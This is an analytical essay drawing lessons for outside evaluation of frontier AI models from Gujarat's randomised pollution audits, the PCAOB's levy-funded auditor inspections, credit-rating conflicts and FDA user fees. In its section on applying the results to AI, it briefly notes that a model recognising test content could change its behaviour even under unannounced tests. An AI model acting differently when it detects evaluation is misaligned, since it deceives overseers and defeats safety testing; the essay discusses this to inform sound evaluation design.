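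Inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly, probably because the extra inspections were poorly targeted. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. Using a model fitted to the trial's results, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. A report on the project's grant, reposted by Grantome, adds that the gains were costly because inspectors had to visit and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

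A levy that doubled the number of inspectors could therefore achieve little if they spent most of their time at plants that were already fairly clean or faced no serious penalty. But the board's own targeting was far from ideal, because it had poor information about pollution. The researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions, and honest audits could provide some of the missing information.

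Randomness helped in the first trial by stopping plants from choosing lenient auditors, but in the second it stopped officials from using what they knew about the worst polluters. A government could therefore let officials decide which companies need the most scrutiny and choose the reviewers at random.

### What Gujarat did next

The board's leaders approved a reform of the audit scheme in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organization that funds evaluations of development policy and helped pay for the trial. The reform assigned auditors at random, set their fees in advance and had academic auditors recheck their work. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also reports that the 2015 guidelines require random assignment.

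3ie describes the reform without mentioning a central pool or a bonus for accuracy. A fixed fee could have some of the same effect as a pool even if the plant paid it, since the plant could not openly offer more for a favorable report. But the trial did not test a fixed fee paid by the plant. It also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects might fade if, for example, the people who repeat the measurements began colluding with the auditors.

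India has since adopted a related idea nationally. Enviliance's *India Publishes Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to Certify Third-Party Auditors* reports that the rules took effect on 29 August 2025 and set certification requirements for private auditors. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that they also provide for random assignment of auditors, and lists auditors' independence and the funding of routine compliance among the challenges the system still faces. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

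### How far the results apply to AI

Duflo and colleagues believe that the same conflict of interest exists in all markets for outside audits, including company accounts and credit ratings. It probably exists in AI too, but the remedies from Gujarat would be harder to use there.

Repeat checks are the hardest part of the Gujarat experiment to transfer to AI. In Gujarat, the colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, and the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant. Collecting and analysing the samples for a full audit cost only about 20,000 rupees ($400). A second AI evaluator could rerun a fixed set of biology questions on the same version of a model, which would reveal whether the first had made up its scores. But a larger worry in AI is that the questions are too easy, and rerunning easy questions would produce the same reassuring score. To show that a test was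 too easy, the second evaluator would have to design a better one, and the first could reply that the two tests measured different things.

This also makes it hard to pay evaluators for accuracy. A bonus for matching the second evaluator's results would encourage evaluators to use the same methods, including weak ones, and a bonus for finding dangers would encourage them to exaggerate those dangers.

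Surprise visits may also help less with AI models. A plant can't clean up for an audit it doesn't expect, but a model that recognises tests from their content could change its behaviour even when a test is unannounced. Evaluators would therefore need tests that closely resemble ordinary use.

Random assignment requires several reviewers who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, whereas outside evaluators of frontier AI are few and specialized. METR and SecureBio, for example, test different things, so a lottery couldn't simply swap them. If only two organizations could do a particular test well, each would expect to be assigned the same developer again soon and might still want to please it. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where reviewers need time to learn a client's business, which is probably true of AI, but these would also give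 reviewers and developers more time to become close. A small market could make each evaluator more protective of its reputation, but Duflo and colleagues note that reporting has not stayed reliable without oversight even in very concentrated audit markets in the United States.

Because there are so few frontier developers, a regulator could examine all of them instead of guessing which of several hundred plants to visit. It would still have to decide which models and dangers deserved the most work. But nobody could run a comparable trial on frontier developers, because random differences between five companies would hide all but the largest effects.

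The law in Gujarat required the audits, and the regulator that received them could punish polluters. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants that later filed audits. Without a mandate, an AI evaluator paid from a central pool would have no such backing.

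## Company audits in the United States: firms hire the auditor, a levy pays the inspector

The United States checks company accounts much as Gujarat checked pollution before the trial, except that it also inspects the auditors. A listed company must hire an outside firm to audit its accounts every year, and it chooses and pays that firm itself. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created in 2002, inspects these firms, and a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers pays for the inspections. Brundage and colleagues want governments to create a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

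### Enron and the end of self-regulation

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships and overstating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Andersen also sold consulting services to Enron, and in 2000 it earned slightly more from these than from the audit, so it risked losing both contracts if it was strict. Its staff destroyed Enron documents as federal investigators began examining the company. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and its clients left. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing remained of the firm.

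Until 2002, American audit firms largely policed themselves, with one firm reviewing another's work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave that job to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects audits and punishes violations. Companies still pay their own auditors, but the Act moved the choice of auditor from executives to a committee of independent directors. It also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

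The committee is supposed to act for shareholders, who are most likely to lose money if the accounts are false. That makes it less dangerous for the audited company to pay its auditor than it was in Gujarat, where the victims of pollution had no say in the choice of auditor. A similar committee at an AI developer would represent its owners, not the outsiders whom a dangerous model could harm.

### How the levy works

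The fee for 2026 totals $306.0 million. According to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026), listed companies owe $280.3 million of it and broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or themselves, owe $25.7 million. Broker-dealers joined the scheme after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 extended the PCAOB's authority to their auditors.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act divides the companies' part of the levy by market value. A company with a 1% share would owe about $2.8 million this year, and one with a 0.001% share would owe about $2,800. The PCAOB's rules exempt companies worth less than $75 million and set a higher threshold for investment funds. Brokers pay according to their capital.

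The PCAOB has to pursue few companies for unpaid fees, because its rules forbid auditors from signing a clean opinion for a company with an overdue fee, unless the company has formally disputed its share. A listed company needs an audit opinion for its annual report, so one that refuses to pay could eventually be delisted. Non-payment also violates federal securities law. If AI developers needed an official certificate to release a model, a government could similarly enforce a levy by withholding the certificate from developers with overdue payments.

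The PCAOB gets very little of its money from the audit firms it inspects, which pay only small registration and annual fees. A large audit firm therefore can't threaten to withdraw a big part of the PCAOB's budget.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, approves both the budget and the fee. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes the process for the 2026 budget. In March 2025, the PCAOB sent the SEC an outline of its plans, and the SEC replied with guidance. The PCAOB then submitted a preliminary budget. SEC staff examined it over several meetings, and the SEC sent formal comments in November. The PCAOB adopted its budget on 19 December, and the SEC approved it on 22 January 2026.

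Funding the PCAOB through a fee does not fully protect it from federal budget politics. The White House budget office has decided that a 2011 law on automatic spending cuts applies to the PCAOB. In 2026, the PCAOB must hold back $20.6 million, or 5.7% of its budget. It can spend each year's withheld money the following year, so the rule mostly delays spending.

### Evidence that inspection improves audits

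Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned reforms in Gujarat, but no researcher has randomly assigned inspections to American audit firms, so the evidence comes from differences in inspections that arose for other reasons.

Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect audit firms on their territory. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it couldn't. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' reported profits also showed fewer signs of manipulation. However, countries that block inspectors may differ in other ways that affect audits, and the comparison can't rule out all of them.

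DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, followed audit firms over time. When inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits of financial controls, the firm later issued more adverse opinions on clients' controls. Some of the additional opinions went to clients whose accounts contained errors and who deserved them, which is evidence that the firms were not just trying to look strict. The firms also charged more, which suggests that they did extra work and that clients paid for at least some of it.

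Investors seem to have trusted companies' profit figures more once PCAOB oversight began. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) used differences in when the new regime reached companies, which depended on when their financial year ended and when the PCAOB began inspecting their auditor. It found that share prices responded more strongly to news about profits after oversight began. This measures how far investors trusted the figures, which is slightly different from whether the figures were right.

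The studies have different weaknesses but reach the same conclusion, so inspection probably improves audits. They provide much less evidence about the levy, because an equally large and competent team of inspectors paid from general taxation might have had the same effect. The case for the levy is that it can keep such a team in place, which depends on how well the levy protects the inspectors' budget.

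### What the inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies every year, and smaller firms at least once every three years. Its main published measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. In 2025, inspectors examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms, according to Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*. The rates varied widely:

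| Type of audit firm | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms inspected every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |
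| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |

The Big Four audit about 80% of the US stock market by value, so their rate matters most to investors. It rose from 12% in 2020 to 16% in 2021 and 26% in 2022, then stayed at 26% in 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. Across all firms, the rate was 46% in 2023, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

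Audits of brokers are much worse. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported faults in 66% of the audits inspected in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before. Sixteen years after Congress gave the PCAOB authority over these auditors, it has no permanent programme for inspecting them, but hopes to set one up by early 2027.

A company's accounts can be correct even when the audit is deficient. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* points out that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. The centre represents the audit profession, and its count evidently leaves out more than half of the 780 audits in the PCAOB's own total. The distinction is still fair, because the accounts may be correct even if the auditor skips a test, just as a model may be harmless even if an AI evaluator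 asks it only four easy questions.

The rates are also a poor guide to trends. The PCAOB picks many audits because they look risky, so the average can change when its selection does. The average can also change if inspectors become stricter or more lenient. In Gujarat, the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent ones taken at the same chimney, but nobody outside the PCAOB regularly repeats its inspections.

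### Costs that fall on small companies

Companies spend far more on the audits themselves than on the fee. The most disputed cost comes from section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It requires executives to assess the company's financial controls, such as rules on who can approve a payment, and the auditor to give a separate opinion on those controls.

Much of this work costs a similar amount whatever the company's size, so it burdens small companies more than large ones, as a flat levy would. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found in 2006 that smaller companies spent a much larger share of their revenue on audits.

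Congress responded in 2010 by permanently exempting the smallest listed companies from the auditor's opinion on controls. In 2012, it exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years. The SEC widened the exemption again in 2020. Each change saved money for companies that could least afford the work, but it also removed a check on their controls, which tend to be weaker.

The Act also burdened small audit firms. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that hundreds of them stopped auditing listed companies after it passed. Those that left tended to do worse audits, so average quality probably rose. AI has far fewer evaluators, so losing some could matter more.

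The mandate was therefore the expensive part for small companies. The levy is roughly proportional to market value and exempts the smallest companies. This suggests that lawmakers worried about AI start-ups should look first at the cost of the required tests, because they can adjust a levy fairly easily.

### How politics reached a levy-funded regulator

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate removed the provision after its parliamentarian advised that it broke the rules for budget bills. The levy did nothing to protect the PCAOB here, because Congress can repeal a levy it has created.

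The SEC had more direct ways to change the PCAOB. It appoints the five board members and, since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010, can remove them at will. In January 2026, it appointed a new chairman and three other new members and kept one member of the previous board. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins predicted "a new day at the PCAOB", according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026). JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that new administrations have replaced board members before.

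The money fell as well:

| Year | PCAOB budget | Fee on companies and brokers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $399.7 million | $374.9 million |
| 2026 | $362.1 million | $306.0 million |
| 2027 | $350 million, awaiting SEC approval in late November 2026 | – |

The 2025 figures come from Mondo Visione's *SEC Approves 2025 PCAOB Budget And Accounting Support Fee*, and the proposed 2027 budget comes from Umesh (2026), *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*. Atkins said the fee "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers", and he presented the cuts as fiscal discipline that would not weaken the PCAOB's mission. He has a point that somebody needs to question the spending of a regulator funded by a compulsory fee. But the official who questions it can also use the budget to change how strictly the regulator works.

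The PCAOB's 2026 budget cut the chairman's salary by 52% and other board members' by 42%. It also lowered pay for the highest-paid staff and planned for 47 fewer employees, leaving 817, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026*. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets the PCAOB match private-sector salaries. In Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*, Kara Stein, then a board member, called this "an essential policy tool" for regulating a complex profession. A public body that tests AI would need the same freedom even more, because developers pay so well, and would probably face the same complaints about its salaries.

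Other changes suggest lighter oversight, though none proves it. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* shows that the PCAOB completed 37 enforcement actions in 2025, about the usual number, but that 31 of them came before its previous chair, Erica Williams, left in July. In August 2026, the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

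The PCAOB also plans to spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' quality control systems, Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. Reviewing these systems might catch the causes of bad audits earlier, but a firm can have excellent procedures on paper and still do poor work.

### Whether the latest results are too good

George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the Big Four improved as much as their 2025 results suggest. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%, compared with the actual 8%. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. Kramer puts the odds that the Big Four's overall fall in 2025 happened by chance at about 1 in 14,000, so something must have changed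 in the audits, the inspections or the final reports.

Audit firms see a draft of their inspection report and have 30 days to object, after which the PCAOB can change it. The firms can then ask the SEC to review the findings. The four reports for 2024 all had the same date, but those for 2025 were spread over nine weeks, with EY's last. Kramer thinks the most likely explanation is that the board intervened in some of them. The PCAOB's new chairman spent 40 years at EY, and the SEC's chief accountant is a former EY partner. Kramer asks whether they stayed out of decisions about their old firm, but he offers no evidence that they didn't, and he admits he is speculating about a secret process.

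The wider results only partly fit his suspicion. Rates fell even further at smaller US firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, from 52% to 18%. A plan to favour the biggest firms wouldn't explain that drop, but softer inspections overall or a real improvement across the profession would. PCAOB Chairman Demetrios Logothetis said in October that the PCAOB was still working out what had caused the results.

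Outsiders have almost no way to settle the question, because the law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections confidential. A law on AI inspections could require the inspector to publish what it removed from a draft and why, perhaps after a delay.

### Credit ratings, where nobody inspected the work

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, originally sold their ratings to investors. Starting in the early 1970s, they switched at different times to charging the companies that issued the bonds. This gave them the same conflict of interest as auditors, but before the 2008 financial crisis they had no equivalent of the PCAOB.

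*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the ratings that Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) gave the same bonds. When Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was concentrated in bonds where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer. This is unusually direct evidence that who pays can by itself change a reviewer's judgment, an effect the trial in Gujarat couldn't isolate.

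Before 2008, banks seeking ratings for mortgage securities could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and pay only for the ratings they published. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that securities with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if banks had hidden the less favourable opinions.

In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, by contrast, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found that collateralized debt obligations, complex securities often built from other securities, defaulted more often when they had top ratings from both Moody's and S&P than when they had a top rating from only one. Shopping can't easily explain this. They argue that agencies instead catered to issuers, raising ratings above what their own models supported when a competitor was more lenient. An issuer may therefore get a higher rating without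 changing agencies, because the possibility that it might switch can be enough.

In 2010, Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed that a public board, rather than the issuer, choose the agency that gives each new security of this kind its first rating. The issuer would still pay for that rating and could buy others from agencies it chose. The board could give more work to agencies with better records. The Senate adopted the proposal as an amendment to the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act.

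Negotiators from the two chambers then replaced it with a study. The final law required the SEC to consider an assignment system after the study, but allowed it to choose an alternative. SEC staff described the options in 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which took place in 2013. The SEC never adopted an assignment system.

Critics had argued that guaranteed business would weaken rating agencies' reasons to improve, and that investors might take an assigned rating as a government endorsement. They also doubted that a board could tell which agencies were accurate. The board could have checked ratings against defaults, even if these took years to appear. A board assigning AI evaluators would find accuracy harder to judge, because the catastrophes evaluators try to predict are rare, and a developer that acts on a warning may prevent the event that would have confirmed it.

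Congress added an inspector through the Dodd-Frank Act. An SEC office now examines every registered rating agency each year, but issuers still choose and pay the agencies.

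## Drug approval in the United States: compulsory trials and user fees

In drug regulation, the industry's money helps fund the officials who decide whether each product can be sold, whereas the levy in company auditing pays for officials who check the auditors. A drug company must run and pay for trials of its own drug, and may not sell the drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies also pay fees that help fund FDA's reviews. In return, FDA aims to decide most applications by agreed deadlines.

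### How a drug reaches the market

The duty to test and the duty to pay come at different stages:

1. The company tests the substance before giving it to people.
2. It runs three phases of clinical trials in people and updates FDA after each phase.
3. It submits the results in an application and pays the application fee.
4. FDA examines the trial results and the proposed label, and inspects the factories.
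5. FDA approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter" explaining why it can't approve the application as it stands. The company can fix the problems and apply again.
6. The company pays an annual fee for as long as the approved drug is on the market.

*Investigating the Food and Drug Administration Biotherapeutics Review and Approval Process* explains that FDA normally can't start its review until the application is complete. For some drugs, the agency accepts sections as the company finishes them, an arrangement it calls rolling review.

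The company pays for the testing of its own product, as the polluting plants did in Gujarat. But FDA can refuse approval if the evidence is weak, and it can influence the test before anyone knows the result. A company can send FDA its plan for an important trial with questions about the design. If the company ignores the answers, it risks spending years on a trial that FDA won't accept.

Companies needed approval to sell drugs long before they paid fees for the reviews. Taxpayers alone funded the reviews until 1992, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, an article written for emergency physicians. The fees paid for more staff so that drugs could be approved sooner.

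### What companies pay

FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists the current rates. The 2027 financial year began on 1 October 2026.

| Fee | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Application that needs clinical data | $4,682,003 | $4,600,753 |
| Application that doesn't | $2,341,002 | $2,300,376 |
| Annual programme fee, per product | $442,213 | $416,857 |

The application fee is due on submission. FDA returns 75% of it if the agency refuses to accept the application for review or the company withdraws the application before that decision. A company that paid for an application and failed to get approval can resubmit it without paying again. The programme fee is charged for each strength of a drug, up to five per application, so the maker of a drug sold in three strengths pays about $1.25 million a year.

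The application fee has risen from $100,000 in 1993, but it is still small compared with the value of an earlier launch. A drug that earns $500 million of profit a year makes about $1.4 million a day, so the fee pays for itself if it brings approval forward by four days.

FDA bases the rates on the revenue it needs and the number of applications it expects. The base revenue for 2027 is about $1.5 billion before adjustments for inflation and other factors, almost 6% more than in 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The rates still fell, which can happen when FDA expects fees from more companies and products.

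Fees from all the industries that FDA regulates now provide about half of its budget. Gardner reports in *Cassidy sets deadline for FDA chief vote* that a Senate bill released in November 2026 would give the agency $7.3 billion, including $3.5 billion from taxpayers. The taxpayers' money also covers work such as food safety, so fees probably pay for more than half the cost of drug reviews.

By law, the fees can add to public funding for drug reviews but not replace it. This rule is meant to stop Congress from using the fees as an excuse to cut its own funding. The article for emergency physicians argues that the fees still weaken Congress's incentive to fund the FDA.

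### Who doesn't have to pay

A small business can ask FDA to waive the fee for its first application. FDA may also waive fees to protect public health, or where a fee would be a significant barrier to innovation, for example because the company has limited resources. These waivers ease the burden that a flat fee places on new entrants. An AI start-up could similarly get its first official review free, although it might still be unable to afford the tests themselves.

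The exemption for "orphan" drugs, mainly those for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 people in the United States, is broader. Their makers owe no application fee unless the application also covers a more common disease. Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers (2024), in *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, found that 53% of the new drugs approved between mid-2012 and 2022 had at least one orphan designation, up from 32% in the previous two decades. Some gained the designation only after their first approval, so not all were exempt. But the exemption, which might have seemed narrow in 1992, now matters for a large part of the industry, and other applicants have to make up the difference.

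The fee system also has a loophole. Companies pay no application fee for a supplement, which is a request to change an existing approval. A company can therefore get a drug approved for a rare disease and later add a common disease, without paying the application fee at either step. FDA has proposed charging half the normal fee for the first such addition from October 2027, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

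Other proposed changes have little to do with the cost of reviews. An application would cost half as much if it included data from an early trial in the United States begun after 1 October 2027, and only American companies would qualify for the small-business waiver. Governments can use discounts on a levy for industrial policy, and they would be tempted to do the same with a levy on AI developers.

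### What happened to review times

Reviews became much faster. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues put the median review time at 26.6 months from 1980 until the 1992 Act, 12.9 months from then until a 2012 law that expanded the faster routes to approval, and 9.9 months from 2012 to 2022. Other sources use different measures but also report faster reviews. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* cites a fall in the average from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

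The fees probably caused much of the early improvement, because they paid for extra reviewers and came with deadlines. But no comparable group of drugs went without fees, so nobody can say exactly how much. These figures cover only approved drugs and measure the time from first submission to approval, including time that companies spent fixing their applications. From 2012 to 2022, 74% of new drugs used at least one expedited route or special designation, up from about half before.

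Companies also brought their drugs to America sooner. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) states that 70% of new medicines were first approved abroad when the Act passed, and that about 70% are now first approved in the United States. The Chamber represents businesses and was arguing for renewal of the fees. Tax rules, prices and research funding could also have influenced where companies applied first.

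Faster approval can save lives. If a drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, getting it to patients 13.7 months sooner (the fall in the median after 1992) prevents about 1,140. If hurried reviews also let through some drugs that each kill 200 people before FDA withdraws them, the faster system would still save lives overall unless it let through about six of them for every drug as useful as the first.

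However, approving a drug early saves few people if it works no better than existing ones. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues found that more than half of new drugs benefited from designations or routes that did not require them to address an unmet need or improve on available treatments. They conclude that Congress achieved its aim of getting more drugs to market faster, but that researchers still need to establish how much patients gain from drugs approved by expedited routes.

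### Approvals just before the deadline

FDA aims to decide 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority applications within six. Congress shortened the standard goal in 1997, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). FDA has no legal obligation to meet these goals, but it must negotiate with the industry again every five years and would not want to do so with a record of missing them.

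Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, tested whether the deadlines made reviews less careful. They examined approval times for all the new active substances that FDA reviewed from 1950 to 2004. After deadlines were introduced, many approvals came right before the deadline. Those drugs were more likely to have later problems, including safety withdrawals and label changes, than drugs that FDA took longer to review.

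One objection is that drugs that are harder to evaluate take longer to review and might cause more problems however carefully the FDA examines them. This could explain why drugs approved in the tenth month did worse than those approved in the fifth, but it doesn't easily explain why the tenth-month drugs also did worse than drugs approved after the deadline, which were presumably at least as hard to evaluate.

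Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported at the time that FDA disputed the finding and had begun preparing a rebuttal. Safety withdrawals are rare, so errors in the records of a few drugs could considerably change a result like this one. The study also can't show what individual reviewers were thinking. FDA can meet a deadline by refusing approval in a complete response letter, so a reviewer with doubts doesn't have to approve the drug. But the Chamber complains that FDA sends too many of these letters for drugs it eventually approves.

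Carpenter and colleagues believed that FDA could keep reviews efficient without the added risk by "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", as quoted in Psychiatric Times. The fees pay for the staff, and a government could collect them without promising a decision by a fixed date. Companies might then object to paying with no guarantee of when they would get a decision.

The proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 keeps the current goals for new drug applications, RAPS reported in August 2026. But it would let FDA extend a deadline once, by three months, when a factory inspection finds problems that the company is trying to fix. It also calls for an outside assessment of first-round reviews, covering the timing of approvals and refusals. The stated aim is to reduce avoidable refusals, missed deadlines and extensions, so the assessors might not look at whether drugs approved at the last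 minute cause more harm.

Deadlines would matter at least as much in AI. A law that guaranteed developers a decision within a week would force every evaluator to hurry, as SecureBio did with OpenAI's Astra, even if a levy paid for plenty of testers.

### Who negotiates the goals

Critics of the 1992 Act argued that it would make FDA too dependent on drug companies for money. This criticism has some force, because FDA and the industry negotiate the fees and the goals together when they renew the agreement every five years. Minutes that FDA published in 2026 show its officials reviewing the programme's finances with negotiators from the drug and biotechnology trade groups PhRMA and BIO, and answering their questions about the draft terms.

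Patients and consumers had a smaller role. FDA consulted them in separate meetings. At the sixth, in April 2026, it gave consumer groups an overview of the proposed agreement, according to FDA (2026). The groups raised concerns about public health outcomes and transparency, and wanted independent researchers to have access to data. In May, after the negotiations had closed, patient and consumer groups asked FDA for short meetings to explain the technical content, and asked whether it would publish its recommended changes to the law. FDA agreed to consider both requests.

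The agreement mostly measures how quickly FDA acts, perhaps because the companies negotiating it care so much about speed. Even one of its safety goals is a deadline, which requires FDA to respond within 90 days to 90% of companies' plans for assessing whether their measures against a drug's serious risks work. A goal for catching dangerous drugs would be harder to write, since nobody knows in advance how many there are.

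The share of reviewed drugs that the FDA eventually approved rose from 60% in the early 1990s to 80% by 2000. Industry capture of the agency would explain the increase, but so would companies learning to submit better applications.

Supporters reply that the fees don't depend on the result. In BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*, the consultant Steven Grossman said of the money, "It does not buy yes." The rules support him, since a company owes the application fee before FDA has made any decision, and the fee is the same whether the application succeeds or fails. One application fee is also only about 0.3% of the programme's base revenue, so FDA has little financial reason to please any single applicant.

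Only approved drugs owe the annual fees, but FDA sets the rates to raise a target sum, so an extra approved drug mainly lowers what everyone else pays. The annual fees therefore do little to weaken this defence. The bigger danger is that officials who know they will have to negotiate the next agreement with the same trade associations might avoid upsetting the industry as a whole, even if no company could punish them alone. An AI regulator funded by a handful of developers would have both problems.

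Congress can reject the terms that FDA and the industry agreed, but it has limited time to do so. The authority to collect fees lapses unless Congress renews it, and Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026) explains that everyone therefore treats the bill as one that must pass. In September 2022, Congress reached a deal four days before the fees would have expired. Al-Faruque (2022) reported in *Lawmakers attach user fees to CR, plan to revisit riders after mid-terms* that Democrats gave up reforms they had wanted to attach, including one on diagnostic tests.

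FDA's current authority to collect user fees expires on 30 September 2027. The agency published the proposed renewal agreement in August 2026 and took public comments until 16 October. It must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). Democrats will control the Senate by then, but a senior FDA official said in early November that the midterm elections were unlikely to affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. Opposition to the fees doesn't follow the usual party lines. In 2025, FDA's deputy commissioner echoed Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s criticism of them, while the Democratic congressman Jake Auchincloss defended them, Citeline's *Debate On FDA User Fee Reauthorization Begins To Take Shape* reported.

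Fees also don't protect FDA from its own political leaders. Under Marty Makary, its commissioner until May 2026, the agency began giving some companies vouchers for faster reviews. Gardner reports that critics inside and outside FDA objected because political appointees, who had usually stayed out of approval decisions, took part in them. Reuters reported in November that FDA had shelved the programme, but the health department denied this.

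### Why companies submit their drugs and pay the fee

Drug companies pay because they can't sell without a review. Suppose a company expects $1 billion of profit from a drug if FDA approves it, the trials cost $300 million, and the chance of approval is 50%. Applying is worth

0.5 × $1 billion − $300 million − $4.6 million = $195.4 million.

The company runs the trials and pays the fee because it would earn nothing from the drug in the United States if it didn't apply for approval. If it could sell the drug without approval, then leaving aside lawsuits and customers' doubts, it could earn the $1 billion without spending anything on trials, even if it still had to pay a fee.

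Officials also don't need to find out which companies secretly skipped a test, because selling a drug without approval is already illegal. The company has to convince officials that its trials were good enough before it earns any money from the drug, so it has a reason to answer their questions fully.

The approval requirement also gives companies a reason to want a well-staffed regulator. A queue at FDA delays their sales, which is why the Chamber urges Congress to renew the fees well before they expire. AI developers that could release models without approval would not have this reason to support a levy, because a backlog in public testing would not delay their sales.

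Without an approval requirement, a levy could still fund tests of models already on sale and research on testing methods, but it would not make a developer wait for the results. The government would also need another way to collect unpaid fees, such as the penalties it uses for unpaid taxes.

However, requiring approval can also lead companies to abandon useful products. If the chance of approval in the example were 25% instead of 50%, the company would lose $54.6 million by applying, so it would abandon a drug that might have worked. Similarly, an AI developer could give up on a useful model if it thought approval too uncertain, and the public would not learn what it had lost.

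### Reviewing models that change every few weeks

The FDA's timetable would be too slow for AI. If a developer released a new model every six weeks, it would have seven newer ones ready before a 9.9-month review of the first was over, and would no longer want to sell the first by the time it was approved.

An AI review could be much shorter. Drug trials have to wait for patients to recover or fall ill, while evaluators can put thousands of questions to a model in a day. The 20 working days that the AEF-1 standard often calls for would fit into a six-week cycle, with two weeks left for fixes and retesting. But two weeks is little time if the evaluators find a serious problem, and every decision would come close to a deadline.

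An AI regulator could borrow some of the FDA's ways of saving time. Under a version of rolling review, evaluators could start on partly trained models and examine each set of results as it became available. They could also comment on the developer's test plan before training ended, to avoid disputes over the choice of tests once the results were known.

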